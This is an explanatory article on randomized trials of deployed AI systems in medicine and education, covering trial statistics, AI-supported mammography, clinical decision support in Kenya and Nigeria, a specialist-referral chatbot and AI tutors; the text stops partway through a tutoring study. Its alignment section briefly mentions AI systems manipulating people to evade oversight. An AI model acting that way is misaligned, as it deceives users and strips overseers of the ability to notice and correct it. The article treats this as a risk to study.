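# Randomized controlled trials of deployed AI systems and what they reveal about harm

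## What is a randomized trial of a deployed AI system, and what counts as harm?

A randomized controlled trial (RCT) assigns people or groups by chance to receive an intervention or not, so that researchers can attribute later differences between them to the intervention. In a trial of a deployed AI system, the intervention is access to the AI. For example, some doctors get a program that drafts their notes, or some pupils get an AI tutor, while the rest carry on as before. Medicine has used random assignment regularly for more than 75 years, according to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the commentary on a widely endorsed checklist for reporting trials. Its use in studying AI is much more recent. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes 33 rules for such studies on the grounds that the field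 has no common standards yet.

Most people who run these trials want to know whether the AI helps. The same design can also reveal harm, including harm that builds up slowly through use, but whether it does depends on what the researchers measure, in whom, and for how long.

### Why assign by chance?

Suppose that of 1,000 patients a hospital sends home in winter, 200 are back within a month. The hospital then buys an AI tool that drafts discharge plans, and in spring only 140 of 1,000 come back within a month. Factors other than the tool could explain some or all of this drop of 6 percentage points. Winter infections have receded, and the doctors have had more practice. The hospital also bought the tool after an unusually bad winter, and unusually bad periods tend to be followed by more ordinary ones even when nobody intervenes, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean.

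Now suppose that in spring the hospital splits 2,000 patients by lottery into two groups of 1,000 and offers its doctors the tool for only one group. In that group 140 patients come back, compared with 150 in the other. The season and the doctors' practice affected both groups alike, so the estimated effect of the tool is a reduction of 1 percentage point, not the 6 points found by comparing winter with spring. If only 120 patients had come back in the group without the tool, the trial would have pointed to harm, a 2-point increase in returns, but comparing winter with spring would still have shown a 6-point improvement.

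Comparing doctors who chose to use the tool with doctors who did not would also fail, because early adopters are often more skilled or more motivated, and their patients might have done better anyway. Assigning the tool by lottery breaks the link between these traits and use of the tool. Hopewell and colleagues explain that a lottery balances the groups on both known characteristics and those nobody thought to record, and that it lets researchers calculate how easily chance alone could have produced the difference they see.

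### The vocabulary of a trial

The groups compared in a trial are called arms. Before the trial begins, the researchers choose a primary endpoint, the one outcome by which they will judge the trial. In the example, this is return to hospital within a month. They may also record process measures, which describe how the work was done rather than what happened to the patient, such as minutes spent on each plan or a reviewer's rating of its quality. A good result on a process measure does not by itself show that patients did better, and randomization does not correct for a badly chosen endpoint. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that when AI summaries save doctors time, this gain in efficiency does not show whether the summaries left out something that mattered to later care.

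A confidence interval is the range of effects compatible with the data. At the usual 95% level, the half-width of the interval in the example is 1.96 × √(0.14 × 0.86/1,000 + 0.15 × 0.85/1,000), or about 3.1 percentage points, so the interval runs from roughly 4 points fewer returns to 2 points more. This is a null result because the interval includes zero. It does not by itself show that the tool has no effect, since the data are compatible with both a useful benefit and a modest harm.

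Sometimes the hospital only needs to know that the tool is not much worse than the old method, perhaps because the tool saves time. It then sets a margin in advance, and a finding of non-inferiority means that the tool is not worse by more than that margin. With a margin of 3 points, the tool is non-inferior, because the interval extends only to 2.1 points worse than the old method.

If each patient is randomized separately, a doctor may pick up an idea from the AI's plan for one patient and use it for a patient in the other arm. To avoid this, researchers often prefer cluster randomization, which assigns whole groups, such as a doctor with all their patients, to one arm. This makes the estimate less precise, because patients of the same doctor tend to resemble one another and so provide less information than the same number of unrelated patients. The standard correction multiplies the variance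 by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of patients per doctor and ρ is the correlation between them. With 20 patients per doctor and a correlation of only 0.05, the variance nearly doubles, and the interval widens to run from about 5.3 points fewer returns to 3.3 points more. The tool then no longer meets the non-inferiority margin, even though the outcomes are the same.

Doctors may also ignore the tool. Suppose they opened the AI for only 600 of the 1,000 patients in its arm. An intention-to-treat analysis compares all 1,000 with the other 1,000, according to the arm they were assigned to. Leaving out the other 400 would undo the randomization, since doctors might have skipped the tool for their sickest patients. This analysis estimates the effect of *offering* the AI, which is what a hospital deciding whether to buy it needs to know. To estimate the effect of actual use, researchers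 can divide the 1-point difference by the 60% of patients for whom doctors used the tool. This gives about 1.7 points, assuming the AI made no difference to patients whose doctors never opened it.

Attrition is the loss of participants or their data after randomization. Hopewell and colleagues report that many medical trials lack outcomes for more than a tenth of their participants. The risk of a misleading result is greatest when people leave the two arms at different rates or for different reasons. If the hospital counts returns by telephoning its patients, it could miss 30 in the AI arm who do not answer because they are in another hospital. It would then count 140 returns in the AI arm against 150 in the other, an apparent benefit of 1 percentage point, when the true figures are 170 against 150, a harm of 2 points. Researchers can calculate bounds on how much missing outcomes could change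 a result.

### Testing the use of a tool

Researchers usually evaluate an AI model with a benchmark, a fixed set of test items on which they score the model's output. No user takes part, so a model may do very well on a medical benchmark while the doctors who consult it do no better than before, because they ask it the wrong questions or ignore it when it is right. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) argues against relying on capability tests alone because effects on people depend on the user, the setting and the course of the interaction.

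A trial of a deployed AI system tests a person or an organization using a tool. Its result applies to that combination of model, staff and routine, and may not hold, for example, in a clinic where no specialist reviews the AI's suggestions. The combination can also change during the trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists, among other threats, developers who update a model without notice and members of the control group who start using a chatbot of their own. When control group members use a chatbot, the difference between the two groups shrinks, so a null result may mean only that both had AI.

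A field trial is an RCT run during real work, care, study or use, with real consequences. Some RCTs are instead vignette studies, in which participants decide on written or simulated cases that affect nobody. Researchers can randomize vignette studies just as strictly, and they know the right answer to each case. But these studies lack the interruptions, time pressure and consequences of real work, any of which may change how carefully someone checks an AI's answer. A study can therefore be randomized without taking place in real use, or the reverse.

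Incident monitoring starts with harm that has already been reported. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) had three language models label 1,339 entries from the AI Incident Database, a collection of reported AI failures. They counted a case as overreliance only when all three models agreed. The yearly number of cases rose as AI came into wider use, though this may reflect more reporting rather than more overreliance. Such a count can include rare, serious events that a trial with a few thousand participants would probably miss. But it has no denominator, because nobody knows how many uses went well, and it doesn't show how often people without AI would have made the same mistakes.

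### Four harms that can go unnoticed

In trial methodology, harms are the unwanted effects of an intervention, and which effects count as harms depends on the context. Hopewell and colleagues give the example of heart attacks, which are a harm in a trial of anti-inflammatory drugs for arthritis but a measure of benefit in a trial of aspirin for people at cardiovascular risk. They also distinguish harms that researchers look for systematically from those they learn of only when somebody reports them. This distinction matters for AI because people affected by the harms defined below may have no reason to report them.

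**Overreliance** is acting on a wrong AI output that the person could have rejected. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without asking whether it fits the patient's symptoms. Many researchers also include letting an AI make a decision it should not make. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that overreliance is a behavior, while trust is a state of mind, so somebody may distrust a system and still follow it to save time. One cause of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated recommendation.

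How often people agree with an AI is a poor measure of overreliance. If the AI is right in 90 cases out of 100, a doctor who accepts all 100 answers has overrelied at most ten times. A second doctor who accepts the same ten wrong answers but rejects ten correct ones agrees with the AI less often and does worse. Rejecting correct answers is underreliance, the opposite failure. To tell overreliance from underreliance, researchers must know which outputs were wrong, for example by planting the errors themselves.

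**Deskilling** is the loss of an ability a person already had, after a tool has taken over its practice. **Failure of skill formation** is not acquiring an ability because a tool did the work through which it is learned. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls the latter "never-skilling", and *AI-induced deskilling in medicine* calls it "upskilling inhibition". It can affect experienced people as well as students, because expertise is uneven. A doctor with twenty years' experience may meet a condition they have hardly ever seen, and if the AI handles it, they may never learn to recognize it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* also describes mis-skilling, in which people learn the AI's mistakes as if they were correct. These effects may not show while people are still using the AI, so a test of skill has to take the AI away.

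**Manipulation** is changing what a person believes or does by bypassing or exploiting their judgment. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) contrast it with rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons and succeeds only if they survive the listener's scrutiny. A manipulator may take advantage of a known bias or misrepresent the facts. Often the target does not realize this is happening, and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) counts such covert manipulation among the most dangerous forms.

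Definitions differ on when manipulation counts as harm. Akbulut and colleagues consider the process always harmful because it undercuts a person's ability to deliberate, even if the attempt fails or the person ends up no worse off. The European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The definition used affects what a trial has to record. Under either one, a change of mind alone is not enough to show harm, since good arguments change minds too.

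### Why alignment researchers care

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. Much of it depends on human oversight, meaning that someone can tell when a system has gone wrong and correct it. Each of the four harms can weaken that ability while users remain satisfied and say so in surveys, because the code runs or the advice feels sound.

Shen and Tamkin (2026) argue in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* that engineers can check AI-written code only if they can read it and find its errors, and that supervising more capable systems becomes harder as those abilities weaken. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a possible loop in which people who lose a skill also become worse at judging when to trust the system that replaced it. Manipulation bears on oversight more directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that manipulative content could help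 AI systems evade oversight in scenarios where people lose control of them.

Few people mind losing their skill at mental arithmetic, and Ibrahim and colleagues grant that losing a narrow skill to a very reliable tool is a lesser concern when mistakes do little harm. But they argue that language models are not reliable across all the tasks people give them, and that the abilities at stake, such as critical reasoning, are the ones people need to notice mistakes. The concern about reliability weakens as models improve, but people will still need these abilities as long as they remain responsible for catching the remaining errors.

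### Harm to whom?

The consequences of using an AI often fall on someone other than the user. When a doctor relies too much on an AI's wrong diagnosis, the doctor is the user, but the patient is the person served and gets the wrong treatment. With an AI tutor, the student is both the user and the person served. In one case that Ibrahim and colleagues cite, lawyers filed a court brief containing six citations to cases that a language model had made up. The lawyers were the users, their client was the person served, and the court and the opposing side were third parties who had to deal with the brief. A trial that surveyed only the lawyers could have recorded their satisfaction with the time saved and missed the effects on everyone else.

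Third parties are the easiest to leave out, and they sometimes distort the comparison between the AI and control groups. If 100 applicants compete for ten interviews, half of them using an AI that improves their applications, the AI group might get six interviews and the control group four. The trial would then show an advantage of two. But without the AI each group would have expected five, so the AI group gained one interview at the control group's expense.

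## Do AI tools in medicine make patients better off?

Some AI tools do make patients better off. A few trials have found fewer deaths, strokes or relapses among patients whose doctors had help from AI, mostly software that analyzes scans or heart recordings. The evidence is weaker for language models that advise clinicians. In the studies described below, clinicians who had access to one usually wrote better notes, but researchers did not find a clear improvement in patients' health.

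### Breast cancer screening

Sweden regularly invites women aged 40 to 74 for mammography, an X-ray examination of the breast. Two radiologists normally read each woman's images. In the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images. The women noticed no difference because the examination stayed the same.

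The primary endpoint was the rate of interval cancers, which are breast cancers diagnosed between a clear screening and the next scheduled one. They tend to be more aggressive than other breast cancers, and some were missed by radiologists at screening. Their rate is therefore a better indicator of patients' health than the number of cancers found at screening, although it does not measure deaths.

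*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI arm and 1.76 in the control arm, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, so they needed to rule out a ratio above 1.20. The interval ends just below that, so AI-supported reading was non-inferior.

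Lund University's press release *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "12 per cent fewer interval cancers", which accurately describes the trial result: 82 women in the AI arm and 93 in the control arm had interval cancers. But the result does not establish that AI prevents 12% of these cancers, because the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The standard error of the difference between the two counts is about √(82 + 93), or 13, so chance alone could easily produce a gap of 11. The finding of non-inferiority does not show a reduction either, since it only rules out a harm larger than the margin.

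The same caution applies to the types of cancer. Gommers and colleagues counted 43 interval cancers of the more aggressive subtypes in the AI arm and 59 in the control arm, a comparison they present as descriptive. This is the largest relative difference they list, but a rough calculation from the counts gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.49 to 1.08 for the ratio, which includes 1 (no difference).

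Non-inferiority is a useful result here because the AI saved so much work. It reduced radiologists' screen-reading workload by 44% in earlier reports from the trial, according to Lund University. A screening program short of radiologists has good reason to want a method that needs far fewer readings and is not much worse, even if it prevents no additional interval cancers.

Radiologists also caught a larger share of cancers at screening with AI (80.5%) than without it (73.8%), a statistically significant difference in sensitivity. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom they correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both arms, so the higher sensitivity did not come with more false alarms.

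Sensitivity depends on how many cancers radiologists find at screening as well as how many they miss, so the higher sensitivity in the AI arm does not prove that the AI reduced the number of missed cancers. The sensitivity percentages and the counts of interval cancers imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers at screening with AI and 262 without, or 29% more. If the AI arm had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 338/(338 + 93), or 78.4%, so most of the increase comes from the additional cancers found at screening. Finding a dangerous cancer early can save a woman's life, but screening also finds some cancers that would never have troubled her, and treating those does harm. Finding either kind raises sensitivity. The trial also does not show how well radiologists who are accustomed to the AI would read without it, a question that other researchers have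 studied in colonoscopy.

### Heart disease and stroke

Few trials of medical AI have a primary endpoint as close to patients' health as MASAI's. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Ang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 randomized trials with about 1.7 million patients, more than 1.5 million of them in a single British trial of AI stethoscopes. Twenty-two of the trials met their primary endpoint, two of them by showing that the AI was non-inferior. The other nine found no significant effect.

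Only three of the 31 trials had what Ong and colleagues call a hard clinical endpoint, such as death or the return of a disease. The rest measured things like the time needed to take an ultrasound image, the number of new diagnoses, or how regularly patients took their medicine. Six trials used the duration of a procedure as their primary endpoint, and AI shortened the procedure in all six.

All three trials with hard endpoints found a benefit:

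- In Taiwan, 15,965 hospital patients took part in a trial of an AI that analyzed electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity, and alerted their doctors. The hazard ratio for death within 90 days, which compares the rate of deaths in the two arms, was 0.83 (0.70 to 0.99).
- In China, a trial with 21,603 stroke patients tested an AI that supported their doctors' decisions. The hazard ratio for a new stroke, heart attack or death from vascular disease within three months was 0.74 (0.58 to 0.93).
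- In a trial with 357 patients in several countries, an AI guided doctors who were destroying small areas of heart tissue to treat an irregular heartbeat. The hazard ratio for its return within a year was 0.30 (0.21 to 0.57).

These results are good evidence that some AI tools help patients, but they don't show that AI succeeds whenever researchers measure patients' health. Researchers may choose hard endpoints mainly when they expect a large effect, and journals may be less likely to publish trials that find nothing. Ong and colleagues had too few trials of each outcome to test for publication bias. They judged only seven of the 31 trials to be at low risk of bias, and about two-thirds of the trials followed patients for less than a year. When they pooled three trials of AI that interprets images, they found 26% fewer major cardiovascular events, but leaving out any one of them made the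 result statistically insignificant.

Results on process measures varied too. In two earlier trials, one in the United States and one in Taiwan, doctors with an AI that read electrocardiograms diagnosed weak hearts in more patients than doctors without it. The much larger British trial introduced AI stethoscopes into routine care, but practices that had them recorded no more new diagnoses of heart failure than practices that didn't (rate ratio 0.94, 0.86 to 1.02).

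Only one of the 31 trials tested a language model. That trial's primary endpoint was whether heart specialists preferred assessments written with the AI or without it.

### A language model in Kenyan clinics

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model's effect on patient outcomes. The trial took place in and around Nairobi, at 16 clinics in the private network Penda Health. Most patients there see a clinical officer, a practitioner with a three-year diploma who often has no senior colleague to consult.

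The tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. As a clinical officer fills in a patient's electronic record, the software checks the entries in the background and displays a color: green for no issues, yellow for minor issues and red for critical concerns. The officer can follow the advice, change it or ignore it. The researchers used cluster randomization, assigning 52 officers to work with the tool and 51 to work without it.

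The primary endpoint was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a hospital or emergency department, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and physicians on an expert panel decided which events counted. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew who had used the AI.

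Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI arm (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control arm (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds ratio was 0.77, with a confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08. Because failures were rare, this ratio means roughly 23% fewer failures in the AI arm after adjustment. The interval includes 1, so the trial did not find a statistically significant difference.

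Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest. That is fair in absolute terms, since they estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 fewer to one more. But the relative benefit could be large, because an odds ratio of 0.55 would mean that the tool prevents over 40% of failures. The researchers planned the trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, so it was likely to miss a smaller benefit.

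The trial showed no sign that the tool harmed anyone. Fourteen patients in the AI arm and 17 in the control arm died or went to hospital, and independent reviewers attributed none of these events to the AI. The paper's summary describes the tool as safe, but its discussion section includes the caveat that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms.

The officers with AI wrote better notes, according to a panel of physicians who reviewed 2,000 visits. The odds of a better rating were about 70% higher in the AI arm for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note. But the trial detected no difference in how often officers used antibiotics correctly or prescribed malaria drugs wrongly, or in how they managed high blood pressure and malnutrition. Patients were equally satisfied in both arms. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 US cents lower per patient in the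 AI arm, more than the 4 cents the language model cost. The researchers added this spending analysis after the trial and do not treat it as confirmatory.

The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool, but had no role in the study, according to Agweyu and colleagues.

### How the rates and the ratio can point in opposite directions

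The failure rate in the Kenyan trial was slightly higher with AI, yet the adjusted odds ratio suggests a benefit. The unadjusted odds ratio is (102/4,591)/(94/4,560), or 1.08. Both ratios are correct, but the unadjusted one pools all patients in each arm, while the adjusted one comes from a statistical model that accounts for each patient's clinic and officer.

Suppose that one of two clinics has sicker patients, and that most of the patients in the AI arm happen to go there.

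| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 60 of 2,000 (3.0%) | 20 of 500 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 3 of 500 (0.6%) | 16 of 2,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics together | 63 of 2,500 (2.5%) | 36 of 2,500 (1.4%) |

The AI reduces failures by a quarter in each clinic, but the combined figures make it look harmful, an effect called Simpson's paradox. Randomizing thousands of patients one by one makes such an imbalance between the arms unlikely. It is more likely when researchers randomize 103 officers, because a few busy officers can shift hundreds of patients at one clinic into the same arm.

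The arms in Kenya were very uneven at some clinics. Zimmerman contributed 1,088 patients to the AI arm and 401 to the control arm, Pipeline 90 and 585, and Kawangware 329 and 24. If treatment failed more often at the clinics where most patients were in the AI arm, that would explain the reversal. This is an inference from the patient numbers, and differences between individual officers may also have contributed. For example, a few officers with many patients and many failures would affect the raw totals more than they affect the model.

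The adjusted ratio is the better estimate of the tool's effect because it corrects for an obvious imbalance. But a result that changes direction with the adjustment is weak evidence of a benefit. Agweyu and colleagues also report that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favored the AI, but these are not 14 independent confirmations, because their model pulls each clinic's estimate toward the average across clinics.

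### What the officers did with the warnings

The expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the Kenyan trial. It rated the AI's advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate in 42. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the officers' decision about whether to follow the advice was justified in only 284 cases.

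The main problem in these cases was underreliance. The advice was neutral or worse in only 82 cases, so at least 634 of the 716 unjustified decisions concerned advice that the panel considered sound. Overreliance on unsafe advice accounts for at most 42. Underreliance is also one possible explanation for the null result, since a warning cannot help a patient if the officer doesn't act on it.

The review of red alerts cannot show that overreliance was rare at these clinics, because it covers only cases that the AI flagged. If an officer prescribes the wrong drug and the software shows green, the officer may feel reassured and not check again, and the panel has no red alert to examine. The sample also contained few wrong outputs, a problem that researchers can avoid by planting errors.

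### Fewer errors on paper

Penda had tested an almost identical version of AI Consult a few months earlier. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool at 15 of the same clinics. They describe this as a quality improvement study, but Penda had in effect randomized the clinicians, separately within each clinic because the clinics serve different populations.

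The main outcome was the number of errors that physicians found in the records. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know about the tool, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. In the main period of the study, clinicians with AI made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. The results for patients were less clear. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could explain. Follow-up calls reached only about 40% of patients.

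The two studies are compatible. In both, the records improved and researchers detected no difference in how patients fared. Korom and colleagues reported a clear success and Agweyu and colleagues reported a null result largely because they chose different main outcomes.

One reason for the gap is that most errors in a record have no visible effect on the patient within a week or two. Judging from the figures in Korom and colleagues, physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without AI, but only about 4% of the patients callers reached were not feeling better. Many illnesses in primary care clear up whatever the clinician does. Some errors, such as missing a case of high blood pressure, may not cause harm until years later. Even if treatment failures had fallen by 13%, as treatment errors did, the failure rate in the later trial would have dropped only from 2.0% to about 1.7%.

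Another reason is that the physicians judged the care from notes that the AI had helped improve. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long in the AI group and 490 in the other group. A clinician who asks a patient about allergies but doesn't write down the answer looks the same on paper as one who never asked. If the tool only gets the first clinician to record the answer, the number of recorded errors falls but the patient's care stays the same. The largest improvement was in history-taking, where one would expect fuller notes to matter most.

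The physicians' ratings were not very consistent either. When two of them rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Korom and colleagues repeated the ratings with language models, which found larger reductions in treatment errors than the physicians had. They suggest this could be an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people start working toward it. The clinicians in the AI group wrote notes for a language model to check, so another language model might rate those notes too favorably.

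Patients' answers can also be a misleading measure of care. Patients who had received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care outside Penda afterward (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%). This comparison is not randomized, but Korom and colleagues think the difference reflects whether patients felt they had got the medicine they needed. A tool that leads clinicians to prescribe fewer unnecessary antibiotics could therefore improve care but score worse on such a measure.

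Staff reports of safety problems suggest that the tool could sometimes prevent serious harm. A young adult with chest pain died after seeing a clinician in the group without AI. The software had been running in the background and had produced several red alerts that the clinician could not see. In the AI group, an infant with low blood oxygen died even though the software had recommended giving oxygen, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw the alert. But staff filed only 12 reports, five from the group without AI and seven from the group with it, which is too few to tell whether the tool makes such deaths less common.

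The documented benefits also depended on a campaign to get clinicians to use the tool. In the first weeks, the two groups left about the same share of visits with an unresolved red alert, 35% to 40%. Penda then coached the clinicians in the AI group and showed them how they compared with their colleagues, and their share dropped to 20%. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which could be due to chance, and 13% afterward. Fewer of the AI group's visits also started with a red alert as the study went on, which Korom and colleagues interpret as learning. The clinicians may instead have learned to write notes that didn't trigger alerts, and nobody tested them without the tool.

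OpenAI funded this study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who rated the visits. The ratings were blinded, which limits how much OpenAI's involvement could have influenced them, but the independent trial is stronger evidence of whether patients benefit.

### Judging care plans with and without the patient in the room

If notes are an unreliable guide to care, researchers can instead ask a doctor who has examined the same patient. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) used this approach at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker saw each patient first and wrote a care plan, then received comments from a language model and could revise the plan. A physician then examined the patient independently, provided the actual treatment, and rated the worker's original and final plans without being told which was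 which.

The study compared two plans for the same patient, one written before the worker saw the AI's comments and one revised afterward. The researchers randomized the order in which the physician saw the plans, but every worker received the comments, so there was no control group without AI. Because the comments never influenced treatment, the study could not show an effect on anyone's health. The comparison is precise because both plans concern the same patient and worker. However, the revised plan always had the benefit of a second look, which might improve a plan even without AI, so the study would tend to overstate the benefit of the AI's comments.

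Even so, the benefit was small. The physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the error rate was 0.9 percentage points lower in the revised plans, with an interval from about 4 points lower to 2 points higher. In the revised plans, the workers left out a needed medicine about 36% of the time instead of 38%, but they ordered more tests that the physicians considered useless. The AI may have helped the workers avoid the most harmful plans, but the evidence was too weak to rule out chance.

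Laboratory tests, whose results can't be influenced by fuller notes, showed something similar. The researchers offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anemia to patients with matching symptoms, and checked whether the workers had planned to test the right people. In response to the AI, the workers dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative, which was an improvement. But they also added 27 tests for anemia and 15 for urinary tract infection, and only one of each was positive. The AI did not significantly change how often the planned treatment matched the test results.

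The workers thought the AI was very helpful. They changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients after reading its comments, and said in 95% of cases that it helped them provide better care. They reported an error by the AI for only 0.5% of patients, perhaps partly because they had to document each error they reported.

Doctors who only read the notes also saw a larger improvement than doctors who examined the patients. Abaluck and colleagues asked academic physicians to review the plans for 59 patients. They found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the error rate was about 16 percentage points lower for the revised plans. The physicians who had examined the same patients saw an improvement of less than 4 points, which was not statistically significant.

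The academic reviewers may still have been right. The disagreement was mainly over patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the AI often suggested more care. The reviewers had more training and may have been better at judging the long-term risks, but the clinic's physicians had met the patients and may have had reason to doubt that more aggressive treatment would work. The 59 patients were also atypical, because the researchers chose cases in which the clinic's physician had seen either a serious problem or a large difference between the two plans.

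Abaluck and colleagues also looked at why the workers' plans improved so little. The AI made about 3.8 recommendations per patient. The researchers used another language model to classify them and found that 53% would have brought the worker's plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest had no clear effect. The workers followed 37% of the helpful recommendations and 34% of the harmful ones, so they were hardly better than chance at telling which advice to reject.

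That matters because hospitals and developers often rely on a human reviewer to filter out an AI's mistakes. The workers were told that the AI could be wrong and to adopt only advice they agreed with. But they were using the AI because they had less training than a physician, which also made its mistakes harder for them to recognize. The physician's plan is an imperfect standard, so some of the advice the researchers counted as bad may have been good. The workers also knew that a physician would treat the patient, which may have made them less careful than in ordinary work.

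Missing information was also part of the problem, because the AI had only the worker's notes. When the researchers gave it the physician's description of the patient's symptoms instead, its advice on laboratory tests improved, but it still made more than one recommendation per patient that moved the plan away from the physician's. A reviewer who reads only the notes has the same limitation, and may find a plan sensible even though it ignores a symptom the worker never noticed.

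Process measures are still worth recording, because they can show an effect in a few thousand visits, while detecting a change in patients' health would take far more. But they are more trustworthy when they come from a source the AI did not help produce, such as a laboratory test or a second examination. There should also be evidence that improving the measure improves health.

### When it is unclear which result is better

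For some process measures, it is unclear whether an increase or a decrease is better for patients. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested a chatbot at two hospitals in western China, where many patients go straight to a specialist without seeing a general doctor first. The chatbot asked patients about their symptoms and wrote a report for the specialist with possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The researchers randomly assigned patients to use it alone, use it with help from staff, or not use it, and analyzed results for 2,069 of them.

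Consultations with the specialist averaged 3.1 minutes for patients who used the chatbot on their own and 4.4 minutes for those who did not use it, a reduction of 28.7%. Patients who used the chatbot also found communication easier, and specialists rated its reports much higher than those they received for the control group. The results were about the same when staff helped patients use the chatbot.

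The chatbot saved the specialists time but made the process longer for patients. The specialists' total time, including reading the report, fell from about 4.5 minutes to 3.4. Patients spent about 3.5 minutes with the chatbot beforehand, which raised their total time from 4.4 minutes to 6.7.

*Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Basu, 2026), a commentary on the trial, points out that the consultations were already very short and that making them shorter is not necessarily an improvement. The specialist might save time because the report already contains the patient's history, or might ask too few questions because the report seems complete. The high ratings are also hard to interpret, because patients knew whether they had used the chatbot and specialists were comparing its reports with control reports that contained only the patient's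 age and sex.

Tao and colleagues looked for signs that specialists were copying the chatbot. They trained a program to tell the specialists' notes on chatbot patients from those on other patients, and it did little better than guessing. This is mildly reassuring, but Basu argues that recording which of the chatbot's suggestions the specialists adopted or rejected would be stronger evidence. A specialist could accept a few wrong diagnoses without making the notes look different overall.

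The trial did not check the diagnoses against an independent standard or count repeat visits or adverse events, so it cannot show whether patients were better or worse off after the shorter consultations. Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026) reports that chatbots may not help people who use them without a doctor make better decisions about their health.

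## Do AI tutors help students learn, and when do they harm learning?

Some AI tutors help students learn, and others make no measurable difference. Harm has appeared mainly where students could get a chatbot to do their practice for them. The best-known case comes from a high school in Turkey, where students with plain access to GPT-4 did better than other students during practice but worse on the exam that followed.

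### A test without the AI

Schools already test what students can do on their own, so trials of AI tutors often end with an exam that students take without the tutor. This is a withdrawal test, which measures how people perform after the AI is taken away. The medical trials described above had no such test.

Effects on exam scores are also easier to detect than effects on treatment failures, which were rare in the Kenyan trial. Scores vary from student to student, so researchers can often detect a moderate effect with a few hundred students. They usually report the effect in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.2 SD would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile.

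In December 2026, the Stanford SCALE Initiative's *Impact*, an online list of randomized trials of AI in education, had 172 entries, not all of them about tutors. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reviews the 14 trials that met its criteria, all of which compared students who had AI with students who didn't, on a test both groups took unaided. The average gain was 0.19 SD (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29), compared with a median effect of 0.10 SD that it cites for 747 trials of educational programs of all kinds. But results across the 14 trials ranged from a large benefit to clear harm.

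### Better practice, worse exam

The harm appeared in a field trial with nearly 1,000 students in the fall of 2023, which Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) describe in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. It covered about 15% of the term's mathematics in three grades. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, students worked on practice problems, and then they took a closed-book exam with very similar problems. Both the practice and the exam counted toward their grades. The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three arms, which differed only during practice:

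- Students in the control arm had their notes and textbook.
- Students in the "GPT Base" arm also had a chat window much like ChatGPT, running GPT-4 with a short instruction to act as a tutor.
- Students in the "GPT Tutor" arm had the same chat window, but its instructions told GPT-4 to give hints and never the full solution. They also included the correct solution and a list of common mistakes, both written by teachers.

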